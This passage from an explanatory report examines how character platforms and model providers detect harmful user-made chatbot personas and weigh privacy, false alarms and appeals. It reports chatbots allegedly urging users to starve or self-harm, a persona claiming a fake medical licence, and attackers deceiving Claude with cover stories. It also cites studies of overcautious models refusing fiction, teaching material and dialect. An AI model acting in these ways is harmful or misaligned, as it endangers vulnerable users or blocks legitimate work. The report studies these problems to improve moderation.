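Here the stricter threshold would lower both recall and precision. At either threshold, more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes, so reviewers could use the score to decide which definitions to test first, but not to justify removing one.

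For the strict nutrition coach, the useful comparison is again with a patient coach whose definition is of similar length, on directions such as harshness and sycophancy. If the two differ only in harshness, the scores just confirm what is obvious from reading the definitions. An unexpected result, such as a high toxicity score for a friendly definition, would be a better reason to investigate, and behavioural tests could then check whether the persona's responses show the trait.

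### The need for access

All of these methods require the model's internal numbers. A company that develops its own model can record them, as can a platform that runs an open model on its own computers. Someone who uses a closed model through a website or programming interface sees only text. Lu and colleagues therefore used three open models, none of them a frontier model, and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode.

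A partial way around this is to have an open model read the text. The probe in *AgentDecept* used the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts produced by Google's Gemini. An outside reviewer could run a character definition through an open model in the same way, but the score would describe the definition's effect on that model, and the model that plays the character may respond differently. Directions also don't carry over between models, so a platform that changes its model has to rebuild them and choose new thresholds.

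## Who can see a definition and who must act on it

Access limits the other detection methods too. Comparing a picture with the text requires access to both, and judging a creator's history requires access to the creator's account. Different companies often hold this information, so the company with the best evidence about a disguised definition may not be the one legally expected to act.

### From the creator to the model

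Suppose the owner of the harmful nutrition coach publishes it on a character platform that rents a model run by another company, the model provider. The platform stores the definition, picture and tags with the owner's account. When a user writes to the coach, the platform sends the assembled prompt to the model provider and shows the user the reply.

| Evidence | Creator | Character platform | Model provider |
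| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the prompt |
| Picture | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Tags and public biography | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Creator's other characters and past removals | Yes | Only those on this platform | No |
| Assembled prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Users' conversations | No | Yes | Yes, as part of each prompt |
| Places where the link circulates | Some of them | Only if it looks elsewhere | No |

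The provider doesn't see a character's public page because the model doesn't need it. If a coach character's harmful purpose shows only in its picture, the provider sees an ordinary strict coach. The provider also cannot easily tell creators apart, because its customer is the platform, which may send thousands of characters through one account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs have an optional field for an anonymised user ID, but this normally identifies the person chatting, not the character's creator.

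The provider's one advantage is that it may serve several platforms, so it could notice that a definition removed from one is still running on another.

A company that develops its own models, as Character.AI does, has the evidence in both of the last two columns. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that state attorneys general say the company links each chat to a user profile and gives risk scores to users it has flagged.

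A company that has the evidence may not use it well. In late 2024, Futurism reporters found Character.AI characters whose biographies advertised skill in suicide prevention but whose conversations romanticised suicide, as Harrison Dupré recalls. Outsiders could notice the contradiction just by chatting with the characters, and the company could have compared the biographies with conversations it already had.

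Parents see much less. The company's parental tool showed how long a teenager spent with each character but not what they discussed, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). A parent would learn little from a harmless character name.

### When users bring their own model

Some users connect a character to a model through their own account with the model's provider. The platform can still read the conversation if the messages pass through its servers. If the user's device contacts the provider directly, the platform may know only that someone opened or downloaded the character. Users can also edit a downloaded definition, so the version that runs may differ from the one the platform approved.

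The provider can now suspend an individual without cutting off a whole platform. But that person may have found the coach in a public catalogue and have no connection to its author. Suspending the account leaves the definition online for everyone else, and the provider may not be able to tell from the prompt which platform it came from.

If a user runs an open model on their own computer, the prompts stay there, so no company can read the conversation, filter the replies or close the account. The user can also choose a model with weak safeguards. The platform hosting the character definition can act only before the download, when it can read the definition and test it on a few popular open models. It can't do this if members of a community share the file privately.

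### How providers look for misuse

Providers receive far too many conversations for people to read, and most are private and harmless. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes one response, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models.

Clio first has a language model summarise each conversation. It converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details, and Clio checks for any that remain. Analysts never see groups below a minimum size.

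Analyzing many conversations together can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. Using its analysis tool Clio, Anthropic found a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines, although the individual conversations looked acceptable. Clio also helped identify false alarms, some of them caused by combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.

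The minimum group size protects privacy but could hide a character with few users. If a group needed 50 users, a coach character with 30 might be merged into a larger group about dieting. Anthropic also ran Clio for safety investigations on only part of its API traffic, and left out some customers, including trusted organisations whose data it had agreed not to retain. For a platform with such an agreement, the provider's column in the table above would contain much less.

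Investigating a particular account can reveal harmful intent that its instructions or individual requests conceal. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, and who gave the tool a file of standing instructions that presented the work as authorised security testing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and had split an attack into tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic eventually detected the group from its sustained activity across many requests and banned its accounts.

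These cases resemble disguised system prompts more closely than anything in the studies of social media posts, because the instructions were plausible and the behaviour that followed contradicted them. But both cases involved hacking, where the model's actions leave clear traces, whereas a companion character may only talk.

In its October 2025 report on malicious uses, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Some of the people it investigated used several companies' models, so each provider saw only part of what they were doing. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and doesn't estimate how many it misses, so its reports show that monitoring accounts can work but not how often it does.

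### Counting flags for each character

A provider investigates accounts, but a character platform can also examine all the conversations with one character together. This could distinguish the two nutrition coaches, because their users differ.

Suppose a classifier flags conversations in which users describe dangerous dieting and receive encouragement. It flags 6 of 300 conversations with the rowers' coach (2 percent) and 60 of 300 with its twin (20 percent). A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The platform needs only two running totals per character to detect this gap, the number of conversations and the number of flags, and nobody has to read a chat at this stage.

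The platform couldn't tell from the totals what either owner intended, but it would have good reason to look at the second coach first and to protect its users. The method is weak for new characters because one flag in five conversations is enough to produce a rate of 20 percent.

### What recent legal actions concern

Most of the recent legal pressure concerns what chatbots say to users, and little of it requires anyone to review a definition before publication.

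| Action or rule | Date | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky's suit against Character.AI | January 2026, unredacted in October | Mainly conversations |
| Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI | May 2026 | Both |
| California's companion-chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Conversations |
| Ofcom's guidance on user-made chatbots | November 2024 | Both |
| States' filings in Character.AI's bankruptcy | October and November 2026 | Mainly stored conversations |

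On January 8, 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its two founders. This was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state alleges that they marketed a product as safe for children while knowing that it was dangerous, in violation of Kentucky's consumer protection law. It is seeking civil penalties and a court order to make the product safe.

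The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint mentions definitions mainly to explain that the model predicts a persona's next words from its "definition" and the chat history. The Attorney General blames the company's design, not the users who write characters. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. The company might be able to use that protection if a character's replies counted as the speech of the user who wrote the character. The Attorney General argues that the replies are the company's own output because the company controls the model, its training and its filters.

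Kentucky filed an unredacted version in October. The filing quotes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly urged one user to starve and encouraged another's self-harm, according to Horwitz's Reuters report, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026). Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. To find out what led to the replies, an investigator would need the assembled prompt, which the company is in the best position to supply.

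*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a journalist who tried the platform in October could not reproduce the behaviour. This is weak evidence against the allegations, since Character.AI had added safeguards since 2025 and the article doesn't specify which characters the journalist tested.

Pennsylvania's case connects a definition more directly to a conversation. A state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company, saying its chatbots illegally hold themselves out as licensed doctors*. One of them, Emilie, had the public description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" (Michigan Public, 2026). The Shapiro Administration, which brought the suit, says a chatbot falsely claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number.

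The description presents a fictional doctor and could belong to a harmless drama. The character claimed to hold a real licence only in conversation, so a reviewer who read just the description might have approved it. The case is also easier to prove because, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a court can stop unlicensed medical practice without evidence that it injured anyone. The company declined to discuss the suit but told Engadget that its user-created characters are fictional and meant for entertainment (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*).

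### California and the United Kingdom

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, applies to operators of companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. For users it knows are minors, the operator must provide further protections, including reminders to take a break at least every three hours.

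These duties apply to conversations, so an operator could comply without reading any definition if its safeguards worked for every character. The required procedure covers suicide and self-harm but doesn't name eating disorders, so it may not cover the nutrition coach. The law doesn't require operators to check characters, but it gives them a reason to, because injured users can sue.

In an open letter of November 2024, the UK regulator Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act covers services where people create chatbots and make them available to other users. Anything such a chatbot produces counts as user-generated content, just as if a person had written it. A published definition is also shared with other users, so the Act's duties on illegal content can apply to both the definition and the conversations.

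Kentucky classifies a character's reply as the company's own content to avoid Section 230, while Ofcom classifies the same reply as user-generated content to bring it under the Online Safety Act. Under either classification, the platform has to act on it. Ofcom's reasoning fits less well when a creator keeps a character private, because no other user encounters the character.

Both approaches focus on the service that users deal with, and the model provider behind it is harder to reach. State attorneys general have still put some pressure on both services and model providers. The Iowa Attorney General published a letter to 13 companies about chatbots that too readily flatter and agree with users. The recipients include Character Technologies and Replika, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

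### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. They reserved the states' right to object later but did not object in that filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

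The states wanted limits on what a buyer could do with the chats, and they worried about the product's safeguards. Character.AI had restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a new owner could reverse those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft sales contract in early November left out all nine of the states' conditions.

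In late November, 42 attorneys general formally opposed the planned sale of users' stored chats. The sale would have covered over 21 million accounts in the United States, and registered minors held at least 2.1 million of these. A buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

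On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. Its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer will keep the service running, and accounts, characters and chat histories will move with it. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court still has to approve both deals, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8. The company expects to complete them around December 31.

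The sale would give the new owner the definitions and conversations that a detector needs, along with responsibility for using them. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, but it can keep that promise only if it knows who those users are. Kentucky alleges that until late 2025 the app accepted whatever birth date a user entered, so some children's chats may be stored in accounts registered to adults.

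### The privacy objection

The sale supports a serious objection to monitoring conversations. People tell companion chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and suicidal thoughts. A company that stores all of this to catch a small number of harmful characters creates an archive that someone can steal, demand in court or buy. Some users may have believed that nobody would see what they wrote. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a US Department of Justice filing that said Character.AI chatbots had assured users they would not share what users told them. The data in the earlier sale proposal included the company's internal risk scores, so a new owner could have received a mistaken flag about a user.

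Much of the detection work doesn't require users' chats. An author who publishes a definition has already shown the character to strangers, and the platform can test the persona with simulated users. When real conversations are needed, as with the two coaches, running totals are enough for a first look. A platform can scan messages as they arrive, keep the totals, delete the text after a fixed period, and let staff read individual chats only for a specific reason.

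When conversations are deleted, investigators lose the record of harm that built up slowly, and a creator who appeals may lose helpful evidence. Ignoring conversations altogether also leaves people unprotected. Kentucky's complaint cites a report that a 13-year-old girl told Character.AI chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help.

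Kentucky is also among the states that opposed the sale, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). One can consistently want a company to respond when a child is in danger and object to it selling the child's messages. The privacy objection is therefore convincing against indefinite storage and loosely controlled access, but much less so against automated scanning with limited retention. The objection is stronger for a private character that only its author uses, because the definition is then as personal as the chats and removing it would protect no other user.

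## False alarms, fiction and the decision to remove

A platform that can see the definition, the account and the conversations still has to decide how much evidence justifies acting against a character. Harmful characters are so rare that even a good detector may flag more harmless characters than harmful ones, so any action the platform takes on flagged characters will also affect innocent authors.

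### Why most flags are mistakes

Shen and colleagues confirmed 2,051 misused GPTs among 755,297, a base rate of 0.27 percent. Suppose a detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate screened the same collection. It would flag about 1,846 misused GPTs and about 7,500 harmless ones, so only one flag in five would be correct. For a base rate *π*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the formula is:

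precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

| False positive rate | Misused GPTs flagged | Harmless GPTs flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1,846 | 37,662 | 5% |
| 1% | 1,846 | 7,532 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1,846 | 753 | 71% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. If a detector caught every misused GPT at a 1 percent false positive rate, only 21 percent of the GPTs it flagged would be misused.

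The true base rate is unknown and probably higher, because the count covers only GPTs whose public text revealed the misuse. A higher base rate raises precision only if the detector can find the additional cases, which are disguised. If the store held another 2,051 misused GPTs and the detector caught a fifth of them, precision would rise only to 23 percent, and overall recall would fall to 55 percent.

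The example's 1 percent false positive rate may be optimistic. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on about 1,400 items from seven safety test sets, roughly half of them harmful. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the harmless items and missed 19.4 percent of the harmful ones. At those rates, it would flag 44 harmless GPTs on the GPT Store for each misused one. Some of the harmless test items are designed to resemble dangerous requests, so ordinary characters should cause fewer false alarms, and larger models would probably do better. But the false positive rate would have to fall about tenfold to reach 1 percent.

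### Writers, teachers and people who rehearse

False alarms affect some users more than others. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, analysed 130 Reddit discussions about moderation in six generative AI tools. Users of all six complained that the tools ignored the context of creative work. They reported having horror and fantasy stories, romance, historical material, autobiography and lessons blocked. One user who asked an image generator for a portrait found that it banned the word "headshot".

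People often post on Reddit because something annoyed them, so these discussions do not show how common false alarms are. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, and they include many examples of tools correctly blocking pornography, scams and hate speech. But they do show a harm that error rates don't measure. One user received so many warnings for harmless requests that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool. Proebsting, Anigboro and Crawford (2024) also ask whose stories won't be told because of such systems.

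Teachers have a related problem, because a lesson about propaganda has to include examples of it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used a collection of mostly Wikipedia articles, and models refused to process some of it. One model would not repeat a passage because it contained derogatory stereotypes, and offered a paraphrase without the demeaning language. The paraphrase would not help a class studying how the stereotypes worked.

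People also use characters to rehearse difficult conversations. A father who wants to practise talking to a daughter with anorexia might write a character who skips meals and lies about it. His definition would share much of its vocabulary with those of the fasting companions that Graphika found, and a detector that responds to the topic alone would flag both. The father's character resists help so that he can practise offering it, whereas the harmful companions praise the user for fasting. A short test conversation would probably reveal that difference.

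### Dialect and reclaimed words

Some people trigger false alarms just by writing the way they speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the data. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect.

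Newer systems have related problems. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model moderators on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. Members of those groups had judged whether each post used the slur in that way or as an insult. The models' agreement with the majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, seven of the eight models scored below zero. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, although its developers designed it mainly for chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

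These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current ones may do better. Explaining reclaimed use in the prompt did not reliably help. It made Llama 3 less accurate. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because the model gave lower estimates of the probability of a violation for both reclaimed uses and insults, by 0.13 and 0.06 respectively.

Human reviewers may not settle these cases either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that members of the same community often disagreed in their judgements. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.06 and 0.21 for the three words, barely above chance. Only 21 people completed the task, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, some of the models' poor agreement must reflect the lack of a settled answer, and asking one reviewer from the community would not provide one.

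*SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that toxicity classifiers can rate other queer slang as just as toxic as reclaimed slurs. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one emotion detector's false positive rate rose from 25 percent on tweets with few features of African American English to 60 percent on tweets with many. The best models in that study also falsely detected anger and disgust more often in this dialect. A detector that scores how harsh a coach sounds could also mistake dialect for harshness.

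Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge in character definitions than in posts. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, but the speaker in a definition is fictional, and the author may not belong to the character's community. A platform could reasonably decide that whether the author belongs to that community matters less than what the character says to the user.

Making the detector less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it, as Sabadin and colleagues point out. A platform would do better to include harmless characters who speak such dialects in its test set, compare false positive rates between groups, and avoid removing anything for its vocabulary alone.

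### Should a platform allow villains?

Dark fiction is the largest source of characters that look harmful but may not be. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sorted 54,591 portrayals of fictional characters by morality and classed 2.6 percent as villains. If a character platform had the same mix, villains would be about ten times as common as misused GPTs were on the GPT Store, so a rule that flagged every villain would mostly flag fiction.

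Yi and colleagues also tested how well language models play such characters. They selected 800 characters, 200 from each of four moral groups, and had another model deduct points when a performance did not fit the role. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between well-meaning characters with flaws and merely selfish ones. The models had particular trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression.

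Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training. They observe that heavily safety-trained models did especially badly, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, safety training has already made fiction worse, and removing villains would make it worse still.

The opposing argument is that a persona can do real harm while in role, as when villain characters gave Wei and colleagues advice on real crimes. Manipulation is a further concern because, unlike in a novel, the character being manipulated in a chat is usually the user. A model that plays a more convincing manipulator may also become better at manipulating the user.

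A rule based on what a persona does to the user, rather than on the character's personality, avoids much of this conflict. A dangerous calorie target is equally dangerous whether a coach or a vampire character sets it, so a platform can allow cruel characters and still prohibit usable harmful instructions and attempts to pressure users about their real lives.

Emotional cruelty is harder to divide this way. An adult may choose a cold, deceitful fictional lover and enjoy the drama, while the same lines hurt another user. Neither the definition nor a test with one simulated user will show which reaction is more common, so labelling the character, setting an age limit and watching how users respond make more sense than banning it.

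### What a platform can do after a flag

A flag does not have to lead to removal. Milder responses are less effective against a determined author, but they also do less damage when the detector is wrong.

| Response | Effect on a harmful character | Cost to a harmless author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer testing | Shows whether the persona breaks the rule | None that the author notices |
| Warning to the author | May prompt a correction | Some editing |
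| Warning label for users | Helps people avoid it, but also find it | Some lost users |
| Age limit | Keeps minors away if age checks work | Loss of younger users |
| Removal from search | Hides it from strangers, but not from people with the link | Few new users |
| Blocking | Stops its use on that platform | Loss of the character |
| Account ban | Also stops the author's other characters | Loss of everything published there |

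OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes how the company moderates custom GPTs. Automated tools check for potential problems, and OpenAI can prevent a flagged GPT from being distributed. The builder can then edit the GPT to remove the problem or appeal within the product. OpenAI bans builders only in a few egregious cases. Users can also submit reports, which automated systems and trained experts review.

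Letting builders edit a flagged GPT is fair to those who made a careless mistake. It also lets a dishonest builder learn by trial and error what the detector reacts to. A platform should therefore retest an edited character's behaviour as well as its text.

Account bans would have had a limited but useful effect on the GPT Store. Of the 1,634 builders of misused GPTs, 1,509 had published only one each. Banning the other 125 would have stopped 542 misused GPTs, about a quarter of the total.

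Age limits help only with harms that are specific to minors. They would not protect an adult with an eating disorder who uses the harmful nutrition coach. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, asked companion services how they protected children in the third quarter of 2025. Character.AI reported that it had changed, or planned to change, its age checks and open-ended chat, while Chub AI blocked or withdrew its service in Australia.

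Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools in late 2024 and found that graded responses were uncommon. The policies of only three tools mentioned warning users about prompts that broke the rules. The policies also treated all prohibited content much the same, except for some illegal material. The study did not cover Character.AI or the rules for custom GPTs. A summary published by the University of Chicago recommends warnings instead of blocks where possible.

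OpenAI now sometimes warns users before taking further action, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. But it counts these warnings as suspensions in its EU figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often it stops at a warning.

### A rule against ambiguity

JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary*, last updated in June 2026, allows moderators to remove anything they consider "vague, misleading, or deliberately ambiguous", internally contradictory, or structured to get around a policy. For example, they can remove a character with unclear or contradictory signs of age under the rule on minors, even if nothing confirms that the character is a child.

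If sexual content must give its characters a clear adult age, moderators don't need to prove a hidden meaning. Authors who only hint at a character's age lose their main defence, that the text never states it. Honest authors can easily meet this requirement, and mistakenly allowing sexual content about a minor could be very serious.

It is too broad as a general rule, though. Good fiction is often ambiguous, and inexperienced writers contradict themselves by accident. Moderators also have to guess whether ambiguity is deliberate, so they still face the problem of intent that the rule seems to avoid. JanitorAI gives only a general reason for a removal and treats its decisions as final. An author who wrote two different ages by mistake may learn only that the character broke the rule on minors, and that label could count against them later.

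A narrower rule would require clarity only about facts that another rule depends on, such as a character's age in sexual role-play. If such a fact is unclear, the platform could hide the character immediately and restore it when the author corrects it. Any other ambiguity would be a reason to test the character rather than remove it.

### Cheap checks for all, costly checks for a few

No single check is likely to be both accurate enough and cheap enough to run on a whole catalogue. Several checks in sequence can do better, because each one passes on only the characters that still look suspicious. The table applies three checks with invented error rates to the GPT Store's numbers.

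| Check | Misused GPTs passed on | Harmless GPTs passed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,051 | 753,246 |
| Fast classifier: keeps 95% of misused, 5% of harmless | 1,948 | 37,662 |
| Model with the full text and policy: 95%, 10% | 1,851 | 3,766 |
| Behavioural test: 90%, 10% | 1,666 | 377 |

Human reviewers would receive about 2,040 GPTs, of which 82 percent would be misused. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated that five minutes of review costs $1.25, so reviewing these GPTs for five minutes each would cost about $2,600, compared with $944,000 for the whole store.

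Money is less of an obstacle to behavioural testing. Writing five questions and judging the answers cost those researchers about 1.3 cents per GPT, so the same test for all 755,297 GPTs would cost roughly $9,700, plus the cost of running them. A platform could afford that. A 59-question test would cost nearly 12 times as much, so it makes more sense to save it for suspicious cases.

If the checks work independently, the cheapest way to order them is by cost divided by the share of characters cleared, lowest first. A model that costs 0.1 cents and clears 90 percent scores 0.11. A test that costs 1.3 cents and clears 95 percent scores 1.37, so running the model first is cheaper even though the test clears more.

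In practice, the checks are not independent, and this matters most for fiction. If the fast classifier flags a horror villain, the next model is likely to flag it for the same reason. If the second and third checks each forwarded 30 percent of the harmless GPTs instead of 10 percent, reviewers would receive 3,390 harmless ones, and only a third of the GPTs they reviewed would be misused. It therefore helps to use different kinds of evidence, such as text first and behaviour second.

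Each check in a series also misses some cases, and the series in the table finds only 81 percent of the misused GPTs. The platform should therefore send a character straight to a later check if it has user reports, suspicious links or a high rate of flagged conversations, even if it passed the first check. For the most serious harms, the platform can skip the fast classifier.

### Thresholds for different harms

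Shen and colleagues applied the same cut-off to every prohibited use, from gambling tips to malware. They chose it by F1 score, which does not weight harms by severity. Their labelled sample of suspicious GPTs shows how other cut-offs would have performed.

| Cut-off | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 60% | 94% |
| 0.70 (used) | 74% | 83% |
| 0.80 | 77% | 53% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 21% |

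For a harm that can kill, the lowest of these cut-offs might be best, since reviewers can sort out the extra false alarms. Raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 would have been a poor choice for almost any harm, because it would have lost three-quarters of the misused GPTs for a small gain in precision.

Hu expresses the trade-off as an average cost per item:

*R* = (1 − *π*) × false alarm rate + *πλ* × miss rate

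Here *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A platform that flags nothing has a false alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1, so its expected loss is *πλ*. At the GPT Store's base rate, gpt-5.4-mini would flag about 44 harmless GPTs for each misused one, so using it gives a lower expected loss than flagging nothing only if *λ* exceeds about 44. For a chatbot that does homework, a *λ* that high would be hard to justify if a flag meant removal, but easy to justify if it meant only a short automatic test.

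The same reasoning gives a threshold for each response. Let *p* be the probability that a character is harmful, *H* the harm that a response prevents if the character is harmful, and *W* the damage it does if the character is harmless. The platform should act when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

*H* should include only what the response adds to milder ones. Once a platform has hidden a character from everyone during a review, for instance, permanent removal prevents little further harm until the review ends. With invented values for *H* and *W*, the thresholds might be:

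| Response | Character that does homework | Character that encourages starvation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer testing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Hiding it during review | 50% | 5% |
| Permanent removal | 95% | 80% |

How many people a character reaches also matters. About 89 percent of ordinary GPTs had 100 or fewer interactions, while one misused GPT had 300,000. Reviewers should check popular characters first, although a character with 30 users can still be dangerous if all of them are ill.

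These thresholds require probabilities that match how often the model is right. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main test were overconfident. A standard correction, called temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of a model's odds by a number fitted to labelled examples. The best number ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across the models, so a score of 99 percent would become 85 percent for the model with the lowest number and 62 percent for the model with the highest.

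Even a corrected score depends on the base rate. About half the items in Hu's test were harmful. Harmful items are much rarer on the GPT Store, so a score that meant an 85 percent chance that an item was harmful in the test would mean about a 1.5 percent chance there, if the model otherwise behaved the same. A 1.5 percent chance would justify closer testing of a character that may encourage starvation, but it is far too low to justify removal. A platform should therefore calibrate its scores on a random sample of its own characters, supplemented with known violations and weighted to match the real base rate.

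### Appeals

Reviewing characters before removing them will not catch every mistake. In a study by Shen and colleagues, two of the researchers checked the GPTs their system had flagged and agreed on only 86 percent of them, so some authors will lose characters that another reviewer would have kept.

Large platforms make many such mistakes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. The share of all decisions that are wrong is probably lower, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Independent bodies also overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, though those few cases are even less typical.

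Only five of the 14 tools in Gao and colleagues' study clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered restricted accounts, not blocked content. One user waited five months to get an account back, a delay that would make an appeal nearly useless to the author of a popular character.

Authors can contest a removal only if they know the reason for it, but a detailed explanation also helps people evade the detector. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and the flagged field without revealing the score or the signals from other accounts. If the author appeals, someone other than the first reviewer should decide the case, and a successful appeal should also clear the author's record.

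Appeals can also provide evidence that no detector has. The platform mistook the trainer's nutrition coach for its harmful twin, and on appeal the trainer could point to the rowing club, its weight limits and its race dates. The twin's owner could invent a club, so the reviewer would have to check the claim. A club website that names the trainer and was online long before the character was created would be good evidence, and checking it would take a few minutes.
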